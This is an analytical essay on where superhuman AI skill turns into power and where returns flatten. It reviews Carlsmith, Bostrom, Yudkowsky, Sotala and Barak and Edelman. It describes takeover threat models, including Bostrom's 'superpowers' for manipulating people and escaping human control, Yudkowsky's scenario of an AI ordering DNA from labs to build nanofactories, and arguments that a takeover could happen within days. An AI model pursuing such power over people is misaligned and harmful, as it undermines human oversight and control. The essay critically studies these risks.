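# Where greater-than-human skill yields power and where its returns flatten

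## What returns to skill are, and why they differ between domains

Returns to skill are what a person, company or machine gains by becoming better at a task. In some tasks, such as chess, the gains continue even at a high level, so a strong program still loses to a stronger one. In other tasks they stop early. A child who has worked out noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn about it, and practice doesn't help anyone call a fair coin toss.

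The difference matters for AI because AI systems now outperform the best people at a growing number of tasks, and the influence they gain depends a good deal on which tasks these are. Heninger and Johnson observed in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that people often assume a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" above humans in virtually every domain. They defined a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argued that the assumption fails in some domains that people care about but holds in many others.

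### Skill, performance and power

People often conflate skill, performance and power when they argue about very capable machines. Skill is the ability an agent brings to a task. Performance is how well the task turns out, which also depends on the agent's tools, information, time and luck. Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, including when others resist.

Greater-than-human skill can bring little power, as the pocket calculator shows. As the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, NASA employed people as "computers" until the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now does arithmetic almost perfectly and better than any of them could, but it has given its owners little power over one another because anyone with ten dollars can buy one.

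Comparing skill fairly requires holding other factors fixed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) does this for scientific reasoning. It defines the more intelligent of two systems with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget as the one whose proposed hypotheses pass tests more often, with extra credit for ranking the good ones near the top. It treats knowledge as a separate quantity, along with control, which is the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. A mediocre system with decisive authority can change far more than a brilliant one that can neither act nor communicate.

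Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar line in their essay on AI as "normal technology". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split the idea of intelligence into capability and power, and use the split to argue that people will keep most of the control even when machines have superior abilities. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and any effect on society, with deployment as a necessary link. That leaves open who holds the power once somebody does deploy the system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation, and warns that power could flow to whoever can most readily use the best systems. The machine may have the skill while its operator has the power. (The paper also traces the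 machines' edge largely to the volume of information they deliver in a conversation, so even "skill" may be a generous word for part of it.)

A little notation helps here. Write *s* for skill, *P* for performance and *W* for power. If everything else stays the same, the chain rule of calculus gives

d*W*/d*s* = (d*W*/d*P*) × (d*P*/d*s*).

The power gained from a bit more skill is the product of two rates: how much the skill improves the result, and how much power the better result brings. If either rate is near zero, extra skill adds almost no power. The first rate is zero for the fair coin, because skill doesn't improve the result, and the second is low for the calculator, because a better result brings little power.

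### Performance ceilings and headroom

The performance ceiling of a task is the best result any agent could reach with the information and resources available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Most adults can learn to play this way in an afternoon, and even a far more intelligent machine could do no better than they do against a careful opponent. The machine might do better against a careless opponent, by steering towards positions where people tend to make mistakes, so the most that skill can achieve in a contest depends on the opponent.

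Guessing a fair coin also leaves no headroom, but for the opposite reason. No one, human or machine, can beat 50 per cent in the long run if they must call before the toss. Heninger and Johnson likewise distinguish tasks so easy that humans do them almost perfectly from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well. The coin's ceiling depends on what information the rules allow, though. It may be much higher for someone who can film the coin in flight and calculate how it will land.

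The returns to skill can also come all at once, after a stretch in which improvement earns nothing. A four-dial combination lock stays shut whether none or three of the digits are right, and opens only when all four are. There is plenty of headroom above a burglar who knows three digits, but the whole reward comes with the fourth. Anyone who watched his takings as he went from knowing no digits to knowing three would wrongly conclude that knowledge of locks was worthless.

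Whether returns look steep or flat also depends on the units. Suppose the burglar has time for only one try. With no digits known, his chance of opening the lock is 1 in 10,000. Each digit he learns multiplies that chance by ten, so the returns are constant when measured as ratios. They rise sharply when measured in percentage points, because the first three digits together raise his chance from 0.01% to 10% and the fourth raises it to 100%.

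Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that measures of AI progress have this problem too. Raising a system's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the average run between mistakes ten times longer. At perfect reliability, accuracy is 100 per cent and the run is infinitely long. Elo ratings, which are fitted to wins and losses in chess, have a similar problem. Calling returns "diminishing" therefore tells us little unless we know what is being measured. For questions about power, the natural measure is whatever the agent wanted, such as money, territory or an open safe.

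### The error that no forecaster can remove

In forecasting, the ceiling can be described exactly. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

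*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Skill can reduce only the (*q* − *p*)² term on the right-hand side. This term, the reducible error, shrinks as the forecast *q* approaches the true probability *p* and vanishes when the two are equal. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error. It does not depend on *q*, so even the best possible forecaster cannot reduce it.

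If an event has a probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. The gap between knowing nothing and forecasting perfectly is 0.04, and the forecaster who says 0.6 has already closed three-quarters of it. On questions like this one, a newcomer of any skill can improve on that forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01.

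That floor depends on what the forecaster knows or is allowed to know. Suppose the event is the passage of a bill, and 0.7 is the best estimate anyone can make from public sources. A lobbyist then learns by telephone whether the committee's chair supports the bill. The bill's chance of passing is 0.95 with the chair's support and 0.45 without it, and the two cases were equally likely beforehand, which is why the public estimate was 0.7. The lobbyist's expected score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15, whereas no one reasoning from public sources alone could have got below 0.21. An agent that is good at acquiring information may therefore get past a limit that would stop an agent that is only good at thinking. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome, even acquiring more information eventually stops helping.

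Small differences in score can also be worth a lot. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the bill passes, and the market sells it for 60 cents because most traders put the chance at 0.6. A trader who knows that the true chance is 0.7 gains 10 cents per contract on average, a return of about 17 per cent, from an advantage of 0.01 in Brier score. The trader's total profit is limited mainly by the number of contracts that other people will sell at that price. So a low ceiling on accuracy does not by itself put a low ceiling on what accuracy can earn, which has to be worked out separately.

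### Why the question matters for AI

Much of the concern about advanced AI depends on the assumption that skill leads to power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he worries about make plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and have "advanced capability", which he defines as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are "scientific research, business/military/political strategy, engineering, and persuasion/manipulation", and he later adds hacking.

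Carlsmith admits that the definition's standard is imprecise, and that how much power a task brings can shift dramatically with changes in society and technology. He also says he chose to err towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith's definition compares systems with the best humans, but how much a system gains by surpassing them depends on how close they already are to the best possible performance. If the best human engineers are far from that limit, a system that surpasses them may go on to build things nobody has thought of. A system that surpasses the best strategists may win only slightly more often if they are already near the limit. Both systems would meet the definition, so each item on Carlsmith's list needs to be checked separately.

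Barak and Edelman have done a rough version of this for a similar list, the "cognitive superpowers" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking and in at least parts of scientific discovery, but they class hacking and technology research as work for engineers and scientists, who do not usually run companies or countries. They are doubtful about long-term strategy because they think the world is too unpredictable to reward very elaborate plans. They are also sceptical about social manipulation, and give the example of a clever adult trying to talk a dog out of a bone. The persuasion results of 2026 weaken that last doubt, since there was evidently some room to do better than experts in written argument. But the results do not settle it, because changing someone's view in a text conversation is much easier than getting them to give up something they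 badly want to keep.

### Four causes of flattening, and three views

Returns to skill flatten for at least four reasons, each with a different way around it. Play may already be near optimal, as in noughts and crosses, so the only way to gain more is to find another game. Chance may decide the remaining differences in outcome, in which case better information can help but better reasoning cannot. Physical law may set the limit. For example, a heat engine working between 800 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 62.5 per cent of its heat into work, however skilled its designer, and improving on that requires changing the temperatures or using something other than a heat engine. Finally, some other input may be scarce, such as experiments, materials or permission, in which case more of that input is needed.

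Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game that was unbalanced against it, and might face hopeless prediction problems where chaos or other agents were involved. He adds that an AI system may stop improving well before it becomes an optimal reasoner, for instance because of limits in its hardware or training data. A plateau in one system's results is therefore weak evidence that the task itself has a ceiling at that level.

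Three views recur in the literature. The first is that greater skill keeps yielding returns, because human abilities are, in Carlsmith's words, "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" and the tasks that confer power leave plenty of room for improvement beyond human level. The second is that strategy and forecasting have low ceilings. Barak and Edelman hold this view, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that more computing power greatly improves theorem proving, coding and chess but has diminishing returns in messier real-world domains. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view, and a reply to them, *ai is not normal technology*, disputes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion in particular. The third view is that other inputs run short before intelligence does. Luuk argues, for example, that even a system that always picks the right hypothesis has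 to wait for the experiment to finish.

These views are more compatible than the debate sometimes suggests. Someone can consistently believe that greater skill keeps improving results in software, that it soon stops helping in election forecasting, and that a new drug has to wait for its clinical trial no matter how skillfully it was designed.

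## The view that greater skill keeps yielding power

People who hold this view see nothing special about the human level of ability. They argue that evolution left our brains at their present size for reasons such as the width of the birth canal. A machine without those limits could keep gaining power as it became more able, much as humans did when they became more able than other apes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known versions of the argument, and Kaj Sotala later checked it against what psychologists know about expertise.

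### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence*, argues that our species owes its dominant position to a few things that human brains can do and other brains cannot. The gorillas' future now depends more on people than on gorillas, and he thinks that ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. Chapter 6 of the book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

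- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

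Bostrom's list resembles Carlsmith's, but he sets a much higher bar than outperforming the best humans. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A program that beats every individual hacker but loses to the world's security teams working together doesn't have a hacking superpower.

This makes it almost true by definition that superpowers bring power. Whether extra skill could produce a superpower is a separate question. If the best human strategists are already close to the performance ceiling, no machine can have a strategizing superpower. Opponents can also change the rules. One member of the reading group predicted that governments would close the stock markets rather than let a trading program take over the world's wealth.

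*Superintelligence 5*, the group's guide to chapter 3, also sets out Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could end up doing the same things. He also expects machines to have large physical advantages, with components ten million times faster than neurons and no skull to limit their size.

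The returns to these forms can differ a lot on the same task. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact online in about a tenth of the time, as the guide points out, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives an example from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game against "The World", a team on the internet in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have done, and Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems would combine their efforts more efficiently, because they could copy a skill from one to another. (He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which he admits weakens the example substantially.)

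### What thinking earns when a mind reinvests it

Yudkowsky's main question is how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He describes the possibilities using *k* from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

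When *k* is below 1, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work *w* might produce an improvement of only log(*w*). Adding this gain to the original work and trying again gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000, the first round gives an improvement of 6.908 (in natural logarithms), the second raises this to 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing.

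With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy but people have time to react. Yudkowsky calls this "combustion" and attributes the rough idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects an "explosion", with *k* well above 1 and very short delays between rounds. An AI system could rewrite its own code or rent more processors within hours, without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky also has to explain how intelligence could lead to physical power, because even an explosion in skill would not bring power by itself. In his main example, an AI system works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting molecules to build tiny factories.

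Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but the nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold was a specialised program and he had a general reasoner in mind. But it suggests that structure prediction was not the only obstacle to nanotechnology.

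### From apes to humans

The favourite evidence for high returns is that a fairly small change in brains took our ancestors from the forest to the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that hominids, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, show no sign of having hit diminishing returns. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".)

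His better argument concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19 per cent, and more thinking brought hardly any benefit, natural selection would favour the energy saving and brains would shrink. But hominid brains grew as they became more efficient, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

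This is decent evidence about the range between apes and humans, but weaker evidence about what lies beyond it. Natural selection also depends on the number of surviving descendants, which is a poor measure of influence. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, whom Yudkowsky uses to mark the upper end of human intelligence, had one child. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do, and that the benefits of more thinking may have levelled off.

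*Superintelligence 8* quotes a different objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that a much larger growth in brains came before humans appeared and brought no comparable leap in power. Bostrom assumes that a supercomputer would compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not control anything. Yudkowsky partly answers this, since he thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from better algorithms rather than larger brains. His answer does not address Davis's point that power arrived in a jump instead of rising steadily with intelligence.

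Culture may explain the jump. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* notes that Bostrom gives cultural transmission a part in human success, and asks why he then credits general intelligence rather than our ability to store and pass on information. Another says that people 20,000 years ago had powers closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, although human intelligence has changed far too little since then to account for the difference. Someone replies that those early people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This supports Bostrom's view somewhat, but early humans also relied on fire, clothing and stone tools, which each generation learned from the one before.

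Yudkowsky argues both sides of the objection. The more we credit writing and large populations for nuclear weapons, the less we can credit individual brains. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, a machine can't repeat the gain.

His first reply is that we may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and text, whereas AI systems could copy entire skills to one another. But he notes that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, yet even perfect sharing might not be enough for them to outdo a hundred million who share imperfectly. That would make it hard to explain why the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have brought such large gains. He is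 willing to believe that our ancestors crossed big thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead.

He has less patience with the idea that human minds are already fully general and can think anything thinkable. Some people will never understand linear algebra. Given endless time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

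The cultural objection seems to be a reason to revise the conclusion more than to reject it. If humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, machines that share it perfectly would excel at the same ability. But the power would belong to a large population of machines that had built up knowledge over time, and some of that knowledge would have to come from slow contact with the world. The ape comparison gives much less support to the idea that a single mind could become powerful simply by being cleverer than everyone else.

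### Limits that belong to brains

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) lists constraints on human intelligence that are unrelated to how useful intelligence is. The birth canal limits head size, brains need a lot of energy, neurons send signals slowly, and wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ended at exactly the level where these constraints stopped human intelligence from increasing. Yudkowsky likewise sees no reason why the difficulty of building minds should rise sharply just past the human level.

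Sotala also looks at differences among people, using a long-running American study of exceptionally talented children. Among those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter went on to earn patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of the top quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19 per cent did. So even among very able people, those with greater ability were more likely to earn patents. Some of his other figures, such as the share who won tenure at leading universities, are harder to interpret because the number of posts is limited, and one person's success can keep someone else from getting a post.

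The coincidence argument is persuasive about minds in general, but it doesn't show that every task leaves room for greater-than-human skill. Adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, even though the birth canal limits the size of their brains. Yudkowsky's examples of human weakness don't show this either. He observes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but a pencil makes up for most of that weakness and a calculator for the rest. The relevant comparison is with people who have their tools and colleagues. Sotala himself allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough that larger brains were still worth having.

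### More from the same evidence

A more capable mind might also learn more from information that people already have. Sotala divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In an awkward rescue, he imagines attaching a harness in different places and notices which would injure the victim.

Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causal factors and six steps. One professor in Klein's research forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he overestimated the government's willingness to close factories. A machine with a larger working memory could track many more factors, and could add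 the government's caution to its model after such an error.

Learning of this kind requires feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters and chess masters, who soon find out whether they were right, perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform poorly. Sotala argues that old records can supply feedback too. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking it. A machine could do the same with millions of recorded conversations. He also thinks that software security and mathematics need little contact with the outside world, but accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

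Poor human performance doesn't prove that a field is unpredictable, either. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theory. But it can be hard to tell whether a field has undiscovered patterns or none at all, and Sotala also cites Klein and Daniel Kahneman's judgement that individual share prices and long-term politics offer practically nothing to learn from.

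Yudkowsky compares a fast machine to an entire civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every inference it can from each piece of data. He thinks people are "overwhelmingly inefficient" at using evidence they have already gathered. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that there must be far more efficient ways to learn than the ones self-driving cars used. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, while self-driving cars took two decades to develop.

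A reader who teaches motorcycling questioned this example. A rider turns right by first nudging the handlebars left. Beginners do this without being told, and often don't believe afterwards that they did it. They may be reusing brain circuits that evolved for balance or for chasing prey. If so, the teenager's twenty hours build on millions of years of earlier learning, and the example is weaker evidence of how little data a mind needs.

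Better inference can't remove irreducible error, so the argument is strongest in fields where much of the current error is reducible.

### Plans that don't need a long forecast

Sotala responds to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up so quickly as we look ahead that more computing power soon stops helping. Sotala agrees that no machine could write a plan for conquering the world that covers every contingency, but he denies that it would need one. Chess experts can't calculate a win from the first move, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. Skill also improves the chances of winning in poker and warfare, even though both are full of uncertainty.

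Adapting can make a plan much more likely to succeed, even if the planner gets no better at predicting which steps will fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each works with probability 0.9. If the planner must commit to everything in advance, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 90 per cent.

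This seems to me the best argument on this side of the debate, and it answers much of Barak and Edelman's doubt about elaborate long-term plans. But it depends on failures being visible and survivable. A burglar who sets off the alarm may not get a second try, and a policy that takes ten years to show results can be corrected only a few times in a career. Human opponents also adapt. Sotala answers that a machine could adapt faster than they do. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, trained for perhaps a year in total before it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional for two decades.

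He concludes that the limits of prediction put no meaningful upper bound on what AI could do, and that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. He bases the claim about timing on having found no way to rule out such a takeover, which is little reason to expect one.

### Whether superintelligence is meaningless or impossible

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is poorly defined and doesn't lie on a single scale, and that we should worry about power instead. The AI Futures Project responds with a 2017 joke paper that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person in length but not in width, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

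That is a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is meaningless. It does less to show that greater skill keeps yielding power, since a machine could be as far above us in intelligence as Mozart was above a shrew and still predict coin tosses no better than we do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no single human level. The best person in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools beat them all. An observer in 1980 would have placed the limit of forecasting at professional pundits. By 2010 it would have been individual superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments,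 and by 2020 teams of them. The group argues that today's champions shouldn't be taken for the limit either, since it could be far higher.

Falling records show that the old champions were below the ceiling, but not by how much. Suppose skill at some task is spread evenly between 0 and 100, with 100 the best possible. The best of 100 villagers will score about 99 on average, and the best of a million people in a city about 99.9999. Larger populations keep producing new champions, even though the village champion was only about a point from perfection. A reader of the essay raised much the same objection, noting that runners keep getting faster by smaller and smaller margins.

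The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, that it is more likely than energy generation to be near its maximum, and that the room for improvement "may not be very much". It adds in a footnote that the limits of forecasting could be anywhere, including exactly where people are now. The group still expects most cognitive skills to have a maximum above the present human level.

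## The view that strategy and forecasting have low ceilings

Several writers who expect AI to do extremely well at technical work take the AI Futures Project's concession about forecasting much further. They think long-term strategy, political forecasting and some kinds of persuasion leave little room to outperform the best humans. Barak and Edelman argue this most fully for strategy. They accept for the sake of argument that machines will one day far outperform people in many fields, and they describe their own claims only as "more likely to be true than false."

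### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon someone can judge the work. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge should stand for a century, because other engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Software, paintings and scientific papers are also short-term goals. The leader of a company or a country has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. Planning to maximise a company's value over the next decade is therefore long-term, while choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term. The classification also depends on how complex the plan is and how many people it involves.

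Barak and Edelman then claim that in any complicated situation, uncertainty grows with the horizon until even the most sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple rule such as "about the same as usual". The horizon is the time between a forecast or decision and the outcome by which people judge it. They illustrate the claim with a sketch rather than a curve fitted to data, but they think weather and economic forecasts behave in roughly this way. They loosely call such systems chaotic.

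Skill also adds little on very easy questions. Barak and Edelman quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments. He advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, on which even fancy statistics do no better than random guessing. Effort helps most on questions in between, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a similar "sweet spot" at medium time horizons.

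A made-up example shows how a sweet spot can arise. Suppose a town's temperature each day keeps 80 per cent of the previous day's departure from the seasonal average, plus a random change. One simple rule always predicts the average, and its mean squared error is 1 in suitably chosen units. Another predicts that the temperature will stay as it is today. The best possible forecast shrinks today's departure by a fifth for each day ahead, and its mean squared error at *h* days is 1 − 0.8²ʰ.

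| Days ahead | Error of "same as today" | Error of "the average" | Lowest possible error | Gain over the better simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The best forecast gains about six times as much at three days as at one, and by the tenth day it gains almost nothing.

Nobody has drawn this curve for companies or wars, so we don't know where their sweet spots end. The end can also move. Barak and Edelman's chart shows that weather forecasts have become much more accurate over the years, though accuracy still falls sharply with the horizon. Even if nobody can see fifty years ahead, it may be possible to see five years ahead better than people do now. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted the essay, suggested that their claim amounts to saying that humans are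 close to optimal at long-term strategy, so that even a brain the size of Jupiter would hardly make a better chief executive, but allowed that they might have meant something weaker.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and advisers, while in the other, AI systems do every job, including the chief executive's. They think an AI engineer may well dominate an unaided human one, but that an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human.

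An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would win market share. The directors can follow the reasoning and check the market share later. An AI chief executive would improve on the adviser only if it chose strategies that had no short explanation. A chess program, for example, may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to each possible reply, and to each reply after that. The sacrifice works only if the player carries the plan through. With a business strategy like this, the directors would have to obey the AI without knowing why.

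Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, since people argue about how well human chief executives performed even after those executives have left. Their doubt is more about power than performance, because a machine gains nothing from an excellent strategy that nobody will carry out.

One reader objected to Barak and Edelman's wider doubt about elaborate plans, because an AI system has to find only one that works, while they have to show that all of them fail. The objection seems too hasty, because the system also has to know which plan will work before it acts, and that again requires prediction.

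They also make an argument about training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after a series of steps, any of which can lead to a dead end, rewards become exponentially rarer as the series gets longer. With a 2 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, about 82 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 13 per cent of hundred-step attempts do. Unlike a chess program, which can go back to an earlier position and try another move, a company can't take back a merger.

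This would explain why machines might learn strategy slowly, but it isn't evidence that strategy has a low ceiling. It is also the part of the argument most vulnerable to progress in AI, because Barak and Edelman wrote in the days of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games.

### The Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from the Swedish army. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the army's enlistment records for men born between 1951 and 1980 with their later careers. About 90 per cent of men born in those years had enlisted, nearly all at 18 or 19. A written test gave them a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle and each point worth half a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores spread around the average). Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and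 gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as perseverance, social maturity and tolerance of stress.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
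| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

The chief executives of large firms average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the cognitive test, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-horizon jobs demand less information-processing ability than medium-horizon jobs. They argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, around three standard deviations above the mean.

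But doctors and economists don't come from the top 0.1 per cent either, so by the same reasoning, information processing wouldn't be the key to medicine or economics. The army's scale can't record a score three standard deviations above the mean, because its top score of 9 covers everyone above 1.75, but a profession that recruited only from the top 0.1 per cent would still average 9. Doctors did score about a third of a standard deviation higher on average than the heads of large firms, but schooling may explain some of this gap. The doctors averaged 17.1 years of education and the executives 15.4, and men with more education tended to have higher cognitive scores. A profession that requires long academic training will tend to select people who do well on written tests, whether or not the daily work rewards the same ability.

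Boards also look for other qualities. Barak and Edelman's table leaves out the leadership score, on which the heads of large firms have the highest average of the occupations Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that selecting for any second trait lowers the average of the first, even if more of the first always helps.

The effect can be large. Suppose boards scored candidates on sixteen unrelated, equally important traits and appointed people from the top 1 in 1,000 on the total. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4 divided by the square root of 16, or about 0.85, on each trait. That is the figure for intelligence among the heads of large Swedish firms. Yet in this example, an extra standard deviation of intelligence adds as much at the top as in the middle. Real traits overlap and nobody knows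 how many matter, but the average score alone isn't enough to tell whether intelligence has diminishing returns or is just one of many traits the job requires.

Another study of Swedish executives fits this explanation. According to Science Norway, the study found that top executives scored in the top 5 per cent of the population on a combination of traits, but one of the researchers said the executives were not a "cognitive elite". In the army data, executives' cognitive scores rise with the size of the firm. This counts somewhat against the idea that ability matters less as decisions grow in scale, although larger firms may simply attract more able applicants.

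The scores also cover only the human range, so comparisons among Swedes are weak evidence about a machine far outside it. Even if charm and luck decide who succeeds among very able people, such a machine might still do better as a chief executive, for example because it could read every email in the company.

Barak and Edelman add that the long-horizon jobs pay better despite the lower scores, and they find it implausible that companies would pay so much and still overlook cleverer candidates who could do the job better. But pay is a poor guide to what extra ability adds. Mayors and the heads of medium-sized firms have the same average scores on both tests, yet the executives earn about 54 per cent more. High pay could even count against their argument. If a company has sales of 10 billion kronor a year, a chief executive who raises profits by 0.1 per cent of sales adds 10 million kronor,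 about five times what the head of a large firm earns. The Swedish figures count against the idea that the cleverest people naturally end up in charge, but they are weak evidence about how much better a machine could do.

### Long plans in science, and growth that continues

A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog objected that scientists and engineers also work to long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but its usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan the structure of a program long before they finish it. By contrast, many companies aim at the next quarter's results and many politicians at the next election.

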